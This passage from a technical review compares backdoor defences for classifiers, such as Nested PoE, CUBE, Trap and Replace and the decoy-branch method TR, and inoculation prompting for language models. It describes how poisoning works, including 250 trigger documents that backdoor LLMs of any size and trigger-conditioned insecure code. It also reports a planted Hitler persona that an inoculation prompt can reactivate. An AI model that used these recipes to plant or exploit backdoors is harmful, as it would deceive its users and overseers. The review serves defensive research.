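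Later work hasn't settled whether several trigger-only models are better than one. *SEEP* compared its method with clustering, DAN, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Z-defence. *BeDKD* (2025), a defence that works on a model after poisoning, used fine-tuning, ONION, IMBERT, TextGuard and W2SDefense as baselines. Neither comparison includes DPoE or Nested PoE. Until someone outside the original group runs both methods with the same tuning, Nested PoE's 50-point advantage on this attack is weak evidence for using several models.

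### Mixtures of triggers

The main argument for Nested PoE is its results against mixed triggers, which are good on TREC. With four triggers, it reduced the ASR from 86.2% to 10.8%, while the new run of DPoE had no effect. On OffensEval, Nested PoE kept the ASR below 2% for each of the four triggers alone, but the ASR rose to 43.6% when the triggers appeared together.

An average over a mixture can also hide which trigger survived. In the four-trigger mixture, the syntactic template and the style each make up a third of the test inputs. An ASR of 43.6% could therefore mean that every trigger works some of the time, or that one of these two works almost every time. The second case is worse for the defender, because an attacker who discovers the surviving trigger can just use that one. Separate figures for each trigger type would have shown which case occurred.

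CUBE, a simpler defence, did better in this case. It clusters the internal representations of the training samples and removes the suspicious groups. On the four-trigger mixture in OffensEval, it had an ASR of 9.6% and slightly higher clean accuracy than Nested PoE. It was far less reliable elsewhere. On TREC, the three-trigger mixture still succeeded 99.7% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 71.8%.

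Graf and colleagues note that Nested PoE often has a lower ASR than a model trained only on clean data, and take this to imply that it can reduce the effects of triggers it hasn't seen. On OffensEval, the ASR may instead be lower because Nested PoE predicts the target label less often. The clean model's ASR is so low there that the target label was probably "offensive", which a clean model rarely assigns to inoffensive tweets. Predicting "offensive" less often would lower the ASR further, with or without a trigger. Without pre-training, Nested PoE had an ASR of 0.5% for rare words, compared with 5.8% for the clean model, but its clean accuracy was only 76.3%, compared with 84.5%. A model that predicted "offensive" too rarely would be expected to show both drops.

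### Pre-training, denoising and depth

Pre-training made the largest difference on TREC, where it lowered the ASR for every kind of attack. Attacks using the syntactic template succeeded 99.8% of the time without pre-training and 4.2% of the time with it. This may be because the first word of a question often reveals its category, since "who" usually asks for a person and "where" for a place. Shallow models could then learn much of the real task before they learned the template, unless the defender had already trained them to detect templates.

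On SST-2, pre-training had the opposite effect for the same trigger, raising the ASR from 12.9% to 40.0%. Graf and colleagues suggest that some triggers transfer less easily than others to triggers of the same type. A model pre-trained on one grammatical template may detect the wrong construction and learn the attacker's more slowly. For the style trigger, pre-training helped on all three datasets, most on OffensEval, where the ASR fell from 48.5% to 0.6%. A defender can't know in advance whether pre-training will help, and has to rely on the pseudo development set to decide whether to use it.

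Removing R-Drop mainly hurt clean accuracy, which fell from 97.6% to 84.4% on TREC with the syntactic template. The effect on the ASR varied. With the style trigger, the ASR rose from 0.6% to 27.8% on OffensEval but fell from 61.3% to 40.4% on SST-2. Graf and colleagues intended R-Drop to protect accuracy, not to lower the ASR, and they point out that the tuning balances the two goals, so each comparison reflects both. The results also fit the expectation that R-Drop penalises unstable predictions rather than a well-learned trigger.

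The other settings mattered less. On the SST-2 mixtures, the ASR changed only slightly with $\beta$ and with the number of layers in the gate. Adding trigger-only models improved the defence but slowed training; with four, training takes about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Doubling the poison rate of the three-trigger mixture slightly lowered the ASR, perhaps because stronger shortcuts are easier for the trigger-only models to learn. CBD showed the opposite trend on images.

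Deeper trigger-only models also gave a slightly lower ASR on the SST-2 mixtures. Graf and colleagues explain that a model with more layers can learn more of the triggers, which leaves the main model less to learn from the poisoned samples. But the trigger-only model was originally kept shallow so that it wouldn't learn the real task. The honeypot defence became worse when its classifier read from higher layers, possibly because its generalized cross-entropy loss downweights samples that the classifier fits poorly. A product of experts doesn't downweight such samples, so a deeper trigger-only model can learn both the trigger and some of the task. The best depth may also differ between triggers. Graf and colleagues expect a rare word to need fewer layers than a grammatical template, but they did not try trigger-only models of different sizes within one ensemble.

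## A removable shortcut branch for image models trained from scratch

DPoE, Nested PoE and the honeypot defence all start from a pre-trained language model, whose features already separate many triggers from the meaning of a sentence. Developers of image classifiers often start from random parameters. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* proposes a defence for this case called Trapping and Removing (TR), which needs no clean data. TR adds a small side branch to the network, trains both on the poisoned data so that the branch learns the backdoor, and then removes the branch.

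### Pre-trained and untrained features

TR's designers argue that defences built for language models rely on a separation between poisoned and clean data that image networks lack when trained from scratch. As evidence, they plotted the features that ResNet-18 computes for CIFAR-10 images, some of them poisoned with BadNets. The poisoned images occupied a sparse and fairly isolated region when the network was pre-trained on ImageNet, but lay among the clean images when it was randomly initialised.

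The plots cover only one attack, and they seem to compare the networks before either has trained on the poisoned data. A network with random parameters hasn't learned to separate anything, so its plot is weak evidence about the features it will have after training. Pre-training doesn't guarantee separation either, since *Secure Transfer Learning* found clean and poisoned features entangled in classifiers built on pre-trained encoders. A safer claim is that a pre-trained network already has useful features for the real task, while one trained from scratch has to learn the task and the trigger at the same time.

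### Trap and Replace needs clean images

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, had already tried to confine a backdoor to a removable part of an image network. They split the network into a stem, which contains most of the layers, and a small classification head, which turns the stem's features into a label. During training, a second head has to reconstruct the original image from the same features. The whole network minimises

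$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda_1\big(\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 + \lambda_2\,\text{TV}(\hat{x})\big),$$

where $x$ is the image, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction and TV, the total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Afterwards, the developer discards both heads, freezes the stem and trains a new classification head on clean images alone.

The reconstruction task changes how the stem arranges its features. Those features still contain information about a visible trigger, since the second head has to reconstruct it as part of the image. Without the task, the stem placed triggered cars among clean aeroplanes, the target class, so even a new head would tend to classify them as aeroplanes. With the task, triggered cars stayed near clean cars, so a new head trained only on images without the trigger is unlikely to classify the two differently.

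On CIFAR-10 with a 10% poison rate, the average ASR over ten attacks fell from 98.0% to 4.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.9%. Both steps were necessary. Replacing the head without the reconstruction task left the ASR of a nearly invisible trigger at 99.99%. The size of the head mattered too, as Wang and colleagues found with four attacks:

| Layers in the replaced head | ASR, range over four attacks (%) | Clean accuracy, range (%) |
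|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0 to 100.0 | 87.5 to 88.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 to 12.7 | 80.0 to 84.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 to 13.8 | 73.5 to 77.4 |

A single layer is too small to hold the backdoor, so much of it stays in the stem. With five layers, the developer has too few clean images to train the new head well. The main experiments on CIFAR-10 used 2,500 clean images. With only 250, the ASR of the nearly invisible trigger stayed below 1%, but clean accuracy fell to 72.0%. TR avoids this loss of accuracy because the main network can work without the part the developer removes.

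*Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022) also targets part of the architecture, but uses "shortcut" to mean a skip connection, a standard link that carries features past some of a network's layers. Its defence weakens skip connections in a trained model and then fine-tunes the model, whereas TR adds a new path before training begins.

### A short path from image to label

TR's side branch runs parallel to the main branch, from the input image to the final classifier, which both branches share. Wherever the main branch halves the height and width of its features, the side branch has one small convolution that does the same. It therefore has two convolution blocks when the main branch is WRN-16-1, a small 16-layer network, and three when it is ResNet-18. Each block also computes an attention map, which scores every position in the image, and multiplies the features by it. This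 should help the side branch focus on a trigger that looks the same in every poisoned image.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave the two branches equal weight and trained them together for five epochs under each of five attacks. The side branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main branch. After one epoch with BadNets, the poisoned images formed a tight cluster in the side branch's features, while in the main branch they were more scattered, often near clean images of their true class. A short path can therefore begin to separate the trigger very early in training, even if there is some entanglement at the start.

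The researchers also measured the gradients on the two branches' logits. For poisoned images, the side branch's gradient grew to more than 20 times the main branch's under BadNets attacks and more than 1,000 times under SIG attacks. For clean images, the ratio stayed near 1. They conclude that the side branch learns the trigger instead of the main branch.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone. If the side branch gives the label $y$ probability $b_y$ and the main branch gives it $m_y$, then with equal weights the gradients on the logit of $y$ are proportional to $b_y(1-b_y)$ and $m_y(1-m_y)$. For a single image, a ratio above 1,000 requires $m_y$ to be below about 0.0003 or above about 0.9997, so the main branch has either ruled out the label or is almost certain of it. Each branch's ASR is better evidence because it directly measures the response to the trigger.

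The side branch's head start doesn't last. The TR paper acknowledges that the main branch eventually learns the backdoor too unless something prevents it. The way TR combines the predictions helps to explain this. DPoE multiplies them, so a confident biased model can bring the loss close to zero without help from the main model. TR averages them:

$$p_k = w_m m_k + w_b b_k, \qquad w_m + w_b = 1.$$

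Suppose the two branches are weighted equally, and the side branch gives the attacker's label a probability of 1 while the main branch gives it almost 0. The combined probability is then only about 0.5, so the loss can reach zero only if the main branch also learns the attacker's label.

### More weight for the less certain branch

TR sets the weights separately for each image, using the entropy of each branch's prediction:

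$$E(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad w_m = \frac{E(m)}{E(m) + E(b)}, \qquad w_b = \frac{E(b)}{E(m) + E(b)}.$$

Entropy is zero when a branch is certain and highest when it gives every class the same probability. The more uncertain branch therefore gets more weight, the opposite of how you would weight two models to get the best prediction.

The side branch learns some easy clean images along with the trigger. If it dominated the prediction for those images, their loss would already be low and the main branch would learn little from them. Removing the side branch would then discard what the model had learned about them. Giving the main branch more weight when it is uncertain makes it learn these images too.

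The same rule makes it harder to keep the backdoor out of the main branch. Suppose the side branch gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.98 and divides the rest evenly among the nine other classes, while the main branch gives each of the ten classes 0.1. The side branch's entropy is about 0.14 and the main branch's is 2.30, so the main branch gets 94% of the weight. The next table compares how strongly this rule and three alternatives push the main branch towards the attacker's label, treating the weights as constants.

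| How the prediction is formed | Gradient size on the main branch's logit for the label |
|---|---|
| Main branch alone | 0.90 |
| Average with entropy weights | 0.56 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.08 |
| Product of experts | 0.02 |

Entropy weights push the main branch towards the backdoor almost seven times as strongly as equal weights do. TR uses entropy weights, so it needs its additional losses partly to counteract this.

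With those losses in place, the researchers tested other branch weights against BadNets. Equal weights kept the ASR at 0%, but clean accuracy was only 82.2%. Giving the main branch a fixed weight of 0.9 raised accuracy to 88.7%, but the ASR rose to 92.3%. Entropy weights gave 89.8% accuracy and an ASR of 0%. Reversing the entropy rule, so that the more confident branch got more weight, gave 88.8% accuracy and also kept the ASR at 0%. Letting the weights vary between images therefore mattered much more than which branch got more weight, at least for this simple trigger.

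### Four losses that separate the branches

The first epoch uses only the classification loss, the cross-entropy of the combined prediction, so that the side branch can find the trigger. TR then adds four losses. Write $f_m$ and $f_b$ for the features that the main and side branches compute for an image. Let $c_m$ and $c_b$ be the averages of those features over all images with the same label in the previous epoch. The four losses are

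$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{feature}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(f_m, f_b)\big], \\
L_{\text{prediction}} &= -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|m - b\|_2\big], \\
L_{\text{cross}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(f_m, c_b) + \cos(f_b, c_m)\big], \\
L_{\text{hold}} &= -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(f_b, c_b)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training minimises the sum of these losses and the classification loss, with the prediction loss multiplied by $\alpha$.

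The feature loss makes the branches represent each image differently, but the shared classifier can still assign both sets of features to the same class. The prediction loss discourages this. It is lowest when both branches are certain and choose different classes, in which case at most one of them can match the training label.

Neither loss determines which branch learns the trigger. The main branch could take over the trigger while the side branch moved to another class, and the two would still disagree. The cross and hold losses prevent this swap by using what the side branch learned in the previous epoch. The hold loss keeps the side branch close to what it learned, which includes the trigger if the first epoch went well, and the cross loss pushes the main branch away from it. Only the side branch has a hold loss, so the main branch is easier to move.

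For a poisoned image, the side branch starts out confident, so the entropy weights favour the main branch, and the classification loss pushes the main branch towards the target label. The prediction loss pushes it away from that label. Over time, the main branch becomes very confident in some other class. Its entropy then falls below the side branch's, so the weight shifts to the side branch, which predicts the target label and so lowers the classification loss.

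In one example from the paper, the side branch gave the target label a probability of 0.99999, with an entropy of 0.0001. The main branch was even more certain of a different class, and the side branch got almost all the weight. On clean images, the side branch becomes confidently wrong, so the main branch keeps the weight and learns the correct label. By the end of training, the side branch assigns nearly every image to the target class.

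The factor $\alpha$ is hard to choose without knowing the trigger. A value of 1 was enough on CIFAR-10, but on GTSRB some attacks still succeeded until $\alpha$ reached 2. Keeping it at 2 throughout training lowered clean accuracy, so the researchers gradually reduced it to 1 over the first 50 epochs. On CIFAR-10, values above 1 made the SIG attack more successful.

### Avoiding the target label

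In the example above, the main branch predicted a class that was neither the target nor the correct one, and removing the side branch doesn't change that. The trigger can therefore still change the finished model's prediction, although it no longer produces the attacker's label. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might label a stop sign carrying the trigger as some other wrong sign instead of the attacker's speed limit.

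The ASR figures support this interpretation. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, TR's ASR was 0.00%. At 90% accuracy, evenly spread errors would put about 100 of 9,000 images in the target class by accident. The main branch therefore seems to have learned that the trigger means "not the target label". ASR doesn't measure how often triggered images get their correct label, and the TR paper doesn't report that accuracy.

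The disagreement also lowers accuracy on clean images of the target class. Since the side branch assigns almost every image to that class, the prediction loss makes the main branch less likely to predict it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class was 84.4% with TR, compared with 90.8% for a model trained normally on clean data, the largest drop among the ten classes.

### The 2026 comparison of defences

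The researchers tested TR against ten attacks, six with wrong labels and four with correct ones (clean-label), and compared it with ten other defences. The main tests used WRN-16-1 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on GTSRB, with a standard poison rate of 10%. For SIG and another clean-label attack, they poisoned half of the target class, or 5% of CIFAR-10, because poisoning 10% of that class made the attacks weak.

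On CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-1, TR reduced the ASR of BadNets from 99.93% to 0.00% and that of Blend from 98.63% to 0.01%. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) reduced these rates to 3.04% and 16.23%, and CBD reduced them to 1.06% and 1.96%. With TR, average clean accuracy over the ten attacks fell from 89.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy also fell by less than one point on unpoisoned data. ABL and CBD did reasonably well on these two attacks but much worse in additional tests with ResNet-18. The next table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in 100 classes.

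| Averages with ResNet-18 (%) | Clean data used | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, ASR | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 94.5 | 94.5 | 96.2 | 75.2 |
| FP | 5 | 20.6 | 91.7 | 19.0 | 70.4 |
| NAD | 5 | 10.3 | 88.6 | 1.4 | 64.8 |
| ABL | None | 28.2 | 83.7 | 39.3 | 62.5 |
| DBD | None | 21.2 | 88.0 | 70.9 | 65.6 |
| CBD | None | 34.7 | 84.7 | 33.3 | 64.0 |
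| ASD | 0.2 | 20.5 | 91.3 | 55.0 | 69.7 |
| V&B | None | 4.3 | 92.9 | 19.5 | 71.5 |
| PIPD | None | 5.3 | 91.3 | 5.5 | 69.9 |
| PDB | 10 | 1.5 | 81.7 | – | – |
| ESTI | 1 | 11.8 | 91.2 | – | – |
| TR | None | 0.4 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 |

FP and NAD repair a model after training, while the other methods change the training itself. TR had the lowest average ASR and the highest defended accuracy on CIFAR-10. It added only about 27% to ordinary training time with WRN-16-1, whereas CBD roughly doubled it.

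The averages for ABL and CBD hide large differences between attacks. On CIFAR-10, ABL kept the ASR below 8% for five attacks, but Dynamic succeeded 94.2% of the time. CBD kept the ASR at 2.1% for BadNets, but it was 79.7% for WaNet and 96.6% for DUBA, which hides its trigger in both the pixels and the frequencies of an image. On CIFAR-100, the SIG attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against either defence. On GTSRB with WRN-16-1, ABL's average ASR was 52.3%, compared with 0.1% for TR.

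Other groups have obtained different results for some of the same combinations. ABL's original paper reported an ASR of 18.5% for Dynamic on CIFAR-10, and CBD's reported 4.2% for WaNet. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023), which introduced ASD, ABL held WaNet to 2.2%, compared with 19.9% in TR's ResNet-18 test. With DBD, the input-aware attack that TR's designers call Dynamic had an ASR of 100%, compared with 17.6% in their test. Differences in the network or settings could explain these gaps, and TR's designers don't describe how they tuned the rival defences. Their ranking is therefore better evidence of TR's consistency than of exactly how weak the other defences are.

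ESTI (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation*) is the newest of the ten rival methods. It separates the suspected samples and trains the model to put them in an additional "trap" class. With PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, ESTI's average ASR was slightly lower than TR's (0.47% against 0.54%). Its average clean accuracy was about six points lower than TR's, mainly because its clean accuracy under SIG fell to 44.2%.

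The comparison omits Trap and Replace as well as two newer defences: Zhao and Wressnegger's HARVEY, and the method in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to work without clean data. TR's designers produced all of its results, including those for attacks designed to defeat it, where the ASR was at most 1.9%. Their paper dates from August 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October, though they have released their code so that others could check the results.

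### Removing the losses one by one

TR is based on the idea that a simple path will capture a simple trigger. An ablation, which removes parts of a method to measure their effect, tested how much protection this idea provides by itself against five attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Losses added to the classification loss | BadNets, ASR (%) | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | SIG | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
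| None | 99.9 | 98.5 | 92.9 | 85.9 | 76.8 | 90.79 |
| Feature, cross, hold | 96.8 | 97.7 | 92.0 | 83.2 | 75.8 | 89.13 |
| Prediction, cross, hold | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.8 | 65.1 | 73.4 | 44.26 |
| Feature, prediction | 97.0 | 0.0 | 83.6 | 88.3 | 0.0 | 36.30 |
| Feature, prediction, hold | 99.7 | 0.0 | 83.6 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 30.07 |
| Feature, prediction, cross | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 80.9 | 49.69 |
| All four | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.48 |

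Two of the published averages don't match the individual results. With only the feature and prediction losses, the five figures average 53.78%, not 36.30%. Adding the hold loss gives an average of 50.01%, not 30.07%. The second published average would be correct if the attack success rate for BadNets were zero, so the error is probably in that column or in an average calculated from older results. Either way, WaNet and Dynamic succeeded against every version that lacked one of the four losses.

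With no additional losses, the mean attack success rate (ASR) across five attacks was 90.79%, no better than the 89.3% on an ordinary network. The side branch learned the trigger first, but the main branch still learned it later. It is therefore unsafe to rely only on the trigger being simple to learn, because the biased model's early advantage helps only if training uses it to keep the trigger out of the main model.

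However, this version apparently kept the entropy weights, which push the main branch to learn whatever the side branch has already learned. The result is a fair test of TR without its losses, but a harsh test of simplicity in general. A product of experts with the same two branches, which the researchers didn't test, would put much less pressure on the main branch to learn the trigger.

The WaNet and Dynamic attacks are hard to defend against partly because some of the training images, 20% for WaNet and 10% for Dynamic, have triggers but correct labels. Like cover samples, these images can slow the learning of the trigger. The side branch then needs more epochs to learn the backdoor reliably, which gives the main branch time to learn it too.

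The same two attacks succeeded when the side branch was the wrong size:

| ASR on CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-1 (%) | One block | Two blocks (standard) | Three blocks | Two blocks without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 81.7 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 81.4 |
| Dynamic | 86.3 | 1.1 | 65.2 | 88.1 |

The researchers suggest that a smaller branch can't learn these triggers reliably. A larger one learns them well but becomes so confident that the entropy weights send the poisoned images to the main branch. Clean accuracy differed by less than two points across these versions, so a defender couldn't use it to tell that the branch was the wrong size. The automatic rule for building the branch chose a size that worked for WRN-16-1, ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18, but a defender with a new network or trigger would have to trust the rule to choose a suitable size.

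### Vision transformers and ImageNet

The ImageNet-1k tests used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The dataset has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The researchers fine-tuned pre-trained transformers of three sizes on data poisoned with BadNets. Each transformer had 12 blocks and the side branch had six, so the branch was much larger than the tiny one in the other experiments.

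| ImageNet-1k, 10% poison rate (%) | ASR without defence | ASR with TR | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with TR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 (smallest) | 97.9 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| ViT-S/16 | 98.1 | 0.6 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| ViT-B/16 (largest) | 97.3 | 0.1 | 81.6 | 81.8 |

At a 1% poison rate, the attack worked only on the largest model, where TR reduced the ASR from 97.0% to 1.3%. In a separate test, the size of the side branch made little difference, with an ASR of 2.7% for one transformer block and about 0.1% for three, six or nine. The researchers attribute this to pre-training, which they say separates clean and backdoor features from the start. But branch size also made little difference against BadNets on the networks trained from scratch, so only a harder attack such as WaNet could test that explanation.

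TR also did well in a test modelled on Tang and colleagues' honeypot experiment, with a pre-trained VGG-16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The ASR was 0.01% for a white square trigger and 0.14% for a black line, compared with 8.81% and 10.81% for the honeypot. Test images from the target class may have inflated the honeypot's figures, so the gap could be much smaller. These experiments show that TR can work at a larger scale and on other architectures, but all of them start from pre-trained models. The evidence for training from scratch comes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, which have small images.

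## Text-generating models and inoculation prompting

The defences described so far protect classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and most of these defences rely on that list. By the end of TR's training, for instance, the side branch assigns nearly every image to the attacker's target class. A chatbot or coding assistant has no such class. An attacker might want it to write insecure code, comply with harmful requests or switch to German, and responses that show the same behaviour may share little wording.

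### A whole response instead of a label

A language model writes a response one token at a time, and its training loss is a sum over those tokens:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A developer could in principle apply a product of experts at every token. But in training, the model predicts each response token $y_t$ from both the prompt $x$ and the earlier response tokens $y_{<t}$. If the trigger makes the response switch to German, the trigger matters mainly for predicting the first German word. After that, even a model that hasn't learned the trigger will predict more German. If learning the trigger lowers the loss on the first of 200 tokens from 6 to 0, the average loss falls by only 0.03, which a defence that compares average losses could easily miss.

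A suitable biased model is also harder to build. In the film-review example, a shallow network can absorb the backdoor just by detecting "cf" and predicting "positive". If the unwanted behaviour is writing working code with a subtle security flaw, a shallow network might detect the trigger but couldn't write the code. The main model would then still have to learn most of the response.

DPoE is also harder to tune for text generation. Its pseudo development set works because a good main model predicts a different label from the attacker's. An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, so even a good model gives any particular long response a low probability, and that low probability doesn't indicate poisoning. Liu and colleagues write that extending DPoE to generation would need "non-trivial adaption" and systematic study. They tested it with Llama 2, but only on text classification.

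Few training-time defences for generative models seem to have appeared in 2025 and 2026, and there is no well-known adaptation of DPoE or the honeypot. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) introduces MB-Defense, a defence for instruction-following models. The defender adds their own triggers to the training data, then neutralises both these and the attacker's in a second stage. This requires no knowledge of the attack pattern, but it removes the backdoor only after the model has learned it.

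Some backdoors in language models may arise without poisoned samples in the usual sense. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* quotes a study that trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. If no training example links 1984 to the malevolent goals, a biased model has no such link to learn and a filter has no example to delete.

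### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Defences that assume a certain poison rate have a further problem with large models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, generally on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

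The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They considered a rise of 50 enough for success, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

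The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Small tests of Z-defence in 2023 had already suggested the same.

A fixed isolation rate makes little sense under these conditions. If Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated 1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens and caught every poisoned document, about 99.98% of the isolated tokens would still be clean, and the model would unlearn them. The method probably wouldn't catch the poisoned documents anyway, because it isolates examples with low loss. A model can't learn to predict random tokens, so its loss on them stays high even after it has learned the backdoor.

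Stopping a biased model early is also risky, because pre-training typically passes over most of its data only once. A biased model stopped after the first 5% of the data would be trained on only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, and even 100 weren't enough to backdoor the full models. Counting suffers less from dilution, because adding clean data with the same mix of labels doesn't lower a planted trigger's z-score. However, counting only works if the defender has labels.

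Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, so their experiments don't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished chatbot. In a separate experiment, where the trigger switched the model's output to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. More complex behaviour might also require more poisoned documents.

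### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting avoids several of these obstacles because it needs no second model, target label or poison rate. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the fine-tuning data that asks for the behaviour they don't want the model to learn. They leave the responses unchanged and remove the instruction when they test the model.

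In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, they put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message. When they tested the model on other questions without that sentence, it answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead asked for capitals during training, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

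The backdoor experiment builds on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues combined 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger string in the user's request, with 6,000 examples of secure code without the trigger. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and aligned ones otherwise. They then repeated the training with each of five system prompts and tested the models without those prompts.

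| Content of the training prompt | What the defender has to know or guess | Effect against the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious only if the exact trigger string appears, otherwise helpful | The trigger and the kind of behaviour | Strong |
| Malicious only if an unusual token appears, otherwise helpful | The kind of trigger and the kind of behaviour | Strong |
| Unusual behaviour only if an unusual token appears | The kind of trigger | Strong |
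| Malicious and evil, with no condition | The kind of behaviour | Much weaker |
| In training to have an unusual behaviour | That something is wrong | Much weaker |

The defender therefore doesn't need to know the trigger or which examples contain it, but does need to guess that the trigger is an odd token. Tan and colleagues didn't test a grammatical template or a writing style as the trigger, and "unusual token" wouldn't describe either one. They also poisoned half of their data, far more than most attackers could manage.

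The triggered examples taught the model to write insecure code, but the experiment also measured only a side effect of this training, harmful answers to eight general questions. In related experiments without a trigger, inoculated models stopped giving most of the harmful answers but kept writing insecure code. An attacker who wanted insecure code might therefore still get it.

### Why a prompt can weaken what the model learns

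Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. For example, if the prompt raises the probability of an unwanted token from 0.05 to 0.90, the gradient on that token's logit shrinks from 0.95 to 0.10.

One can compare this to a product of experts, though that is an interpretation, not a result of the study. The model's own reaction to the inoculation prompt takes the place of DPoE's trigger-only model. But removing the prompt, unlike discarding a trigger-only model, leaves everything that was learned in the model's parameters.

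The best evidence for the account is that the meaning of the prompt matters. In the insecure-code experiments without a trigger, a prompt that described code with subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught another model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a character named Alice speaks German. "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation against German, but it failed without that earlier teaching. The effect was weaker in a second version, where Alice wrote in capitals.

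This account can also explain why the unconditional prompts did badly in the backdoor experiment. The 6,000 secure examples contradict an instruction to be malicious, so training on them teaches the model to ignore the instruction. The trigger then remains the best predictor of insecure code. In *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a member of Tan's team similarly argues that the prompt has to be consistent with all the data.

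A researcher from a concurrent study by Wichers and colleagues reports a conflicting result in the same discussion. Half of that study's training data consisted of correct programs and half of programs that cheated on their tests. A prompt encouraging cheating worked well even though it accompanied both halves. The results may differ because that data contained no planted trigger. In backdoored data, the trigger separates the two halves perfectly, so the model can easily rely on it instead of the prompt.

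A more basic objection is that any fixed training prompt might have a similar effect. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché and Warncke argue that a model can tie everything it learns to the prompt it saw during training, so its behaviour changes when the prompt is removed, whatever the prompt means. To test this, *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* repeats seven earlier experiments and adds irrelevant prompts for comparison. The failure of some prompts in Tan and colleagues' tests is evidence that meaning matters too, but removing the training prompt could still explain part of the effect.

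### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

If the unwanted behaviour stays in the model, other prompts may activate it. Tan and colleagues found that their models became misaligned again when told that they were evil, and to some extent when told that they wrote secure code. When *Inoculation Prompting* appeared at ICLR 2026, its subtitle had changed from "can suppress them" to "can reduce trait expression".

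In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this at a more realistic poison rate. They mixed 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples, so about 3% of the data was poisoned. The 90 questions all asked for the same distinctive answer format, which served as the trigger. When a question about its name asked for that format, the model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers.

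The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with the trigger but without the system prompt, seven claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time, and the inoculation clearly failed in only one. The prompt doesn't mention a trigger, but it is conditional on roleplaying, so ordinary answers don't contradict it. This fits the explanation of why unconditional prompts failed in the earlier experiment.

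With the trigger and the inoculation prompt together, the rate rose to nearly 100%, compared with the original 31%. Some models also claimed to be Hitler when prompted to be funny while roleplaying, or even when prompted never to adopt unexpected characters. A second inoculation prompt worked in every run, and the persona returned only under prompts very similar to it. A defender would therefore have to test many system prompts without knowing which are risky. Someone who controlled the system prompt could also use the inoculation prompt as a new trigger.

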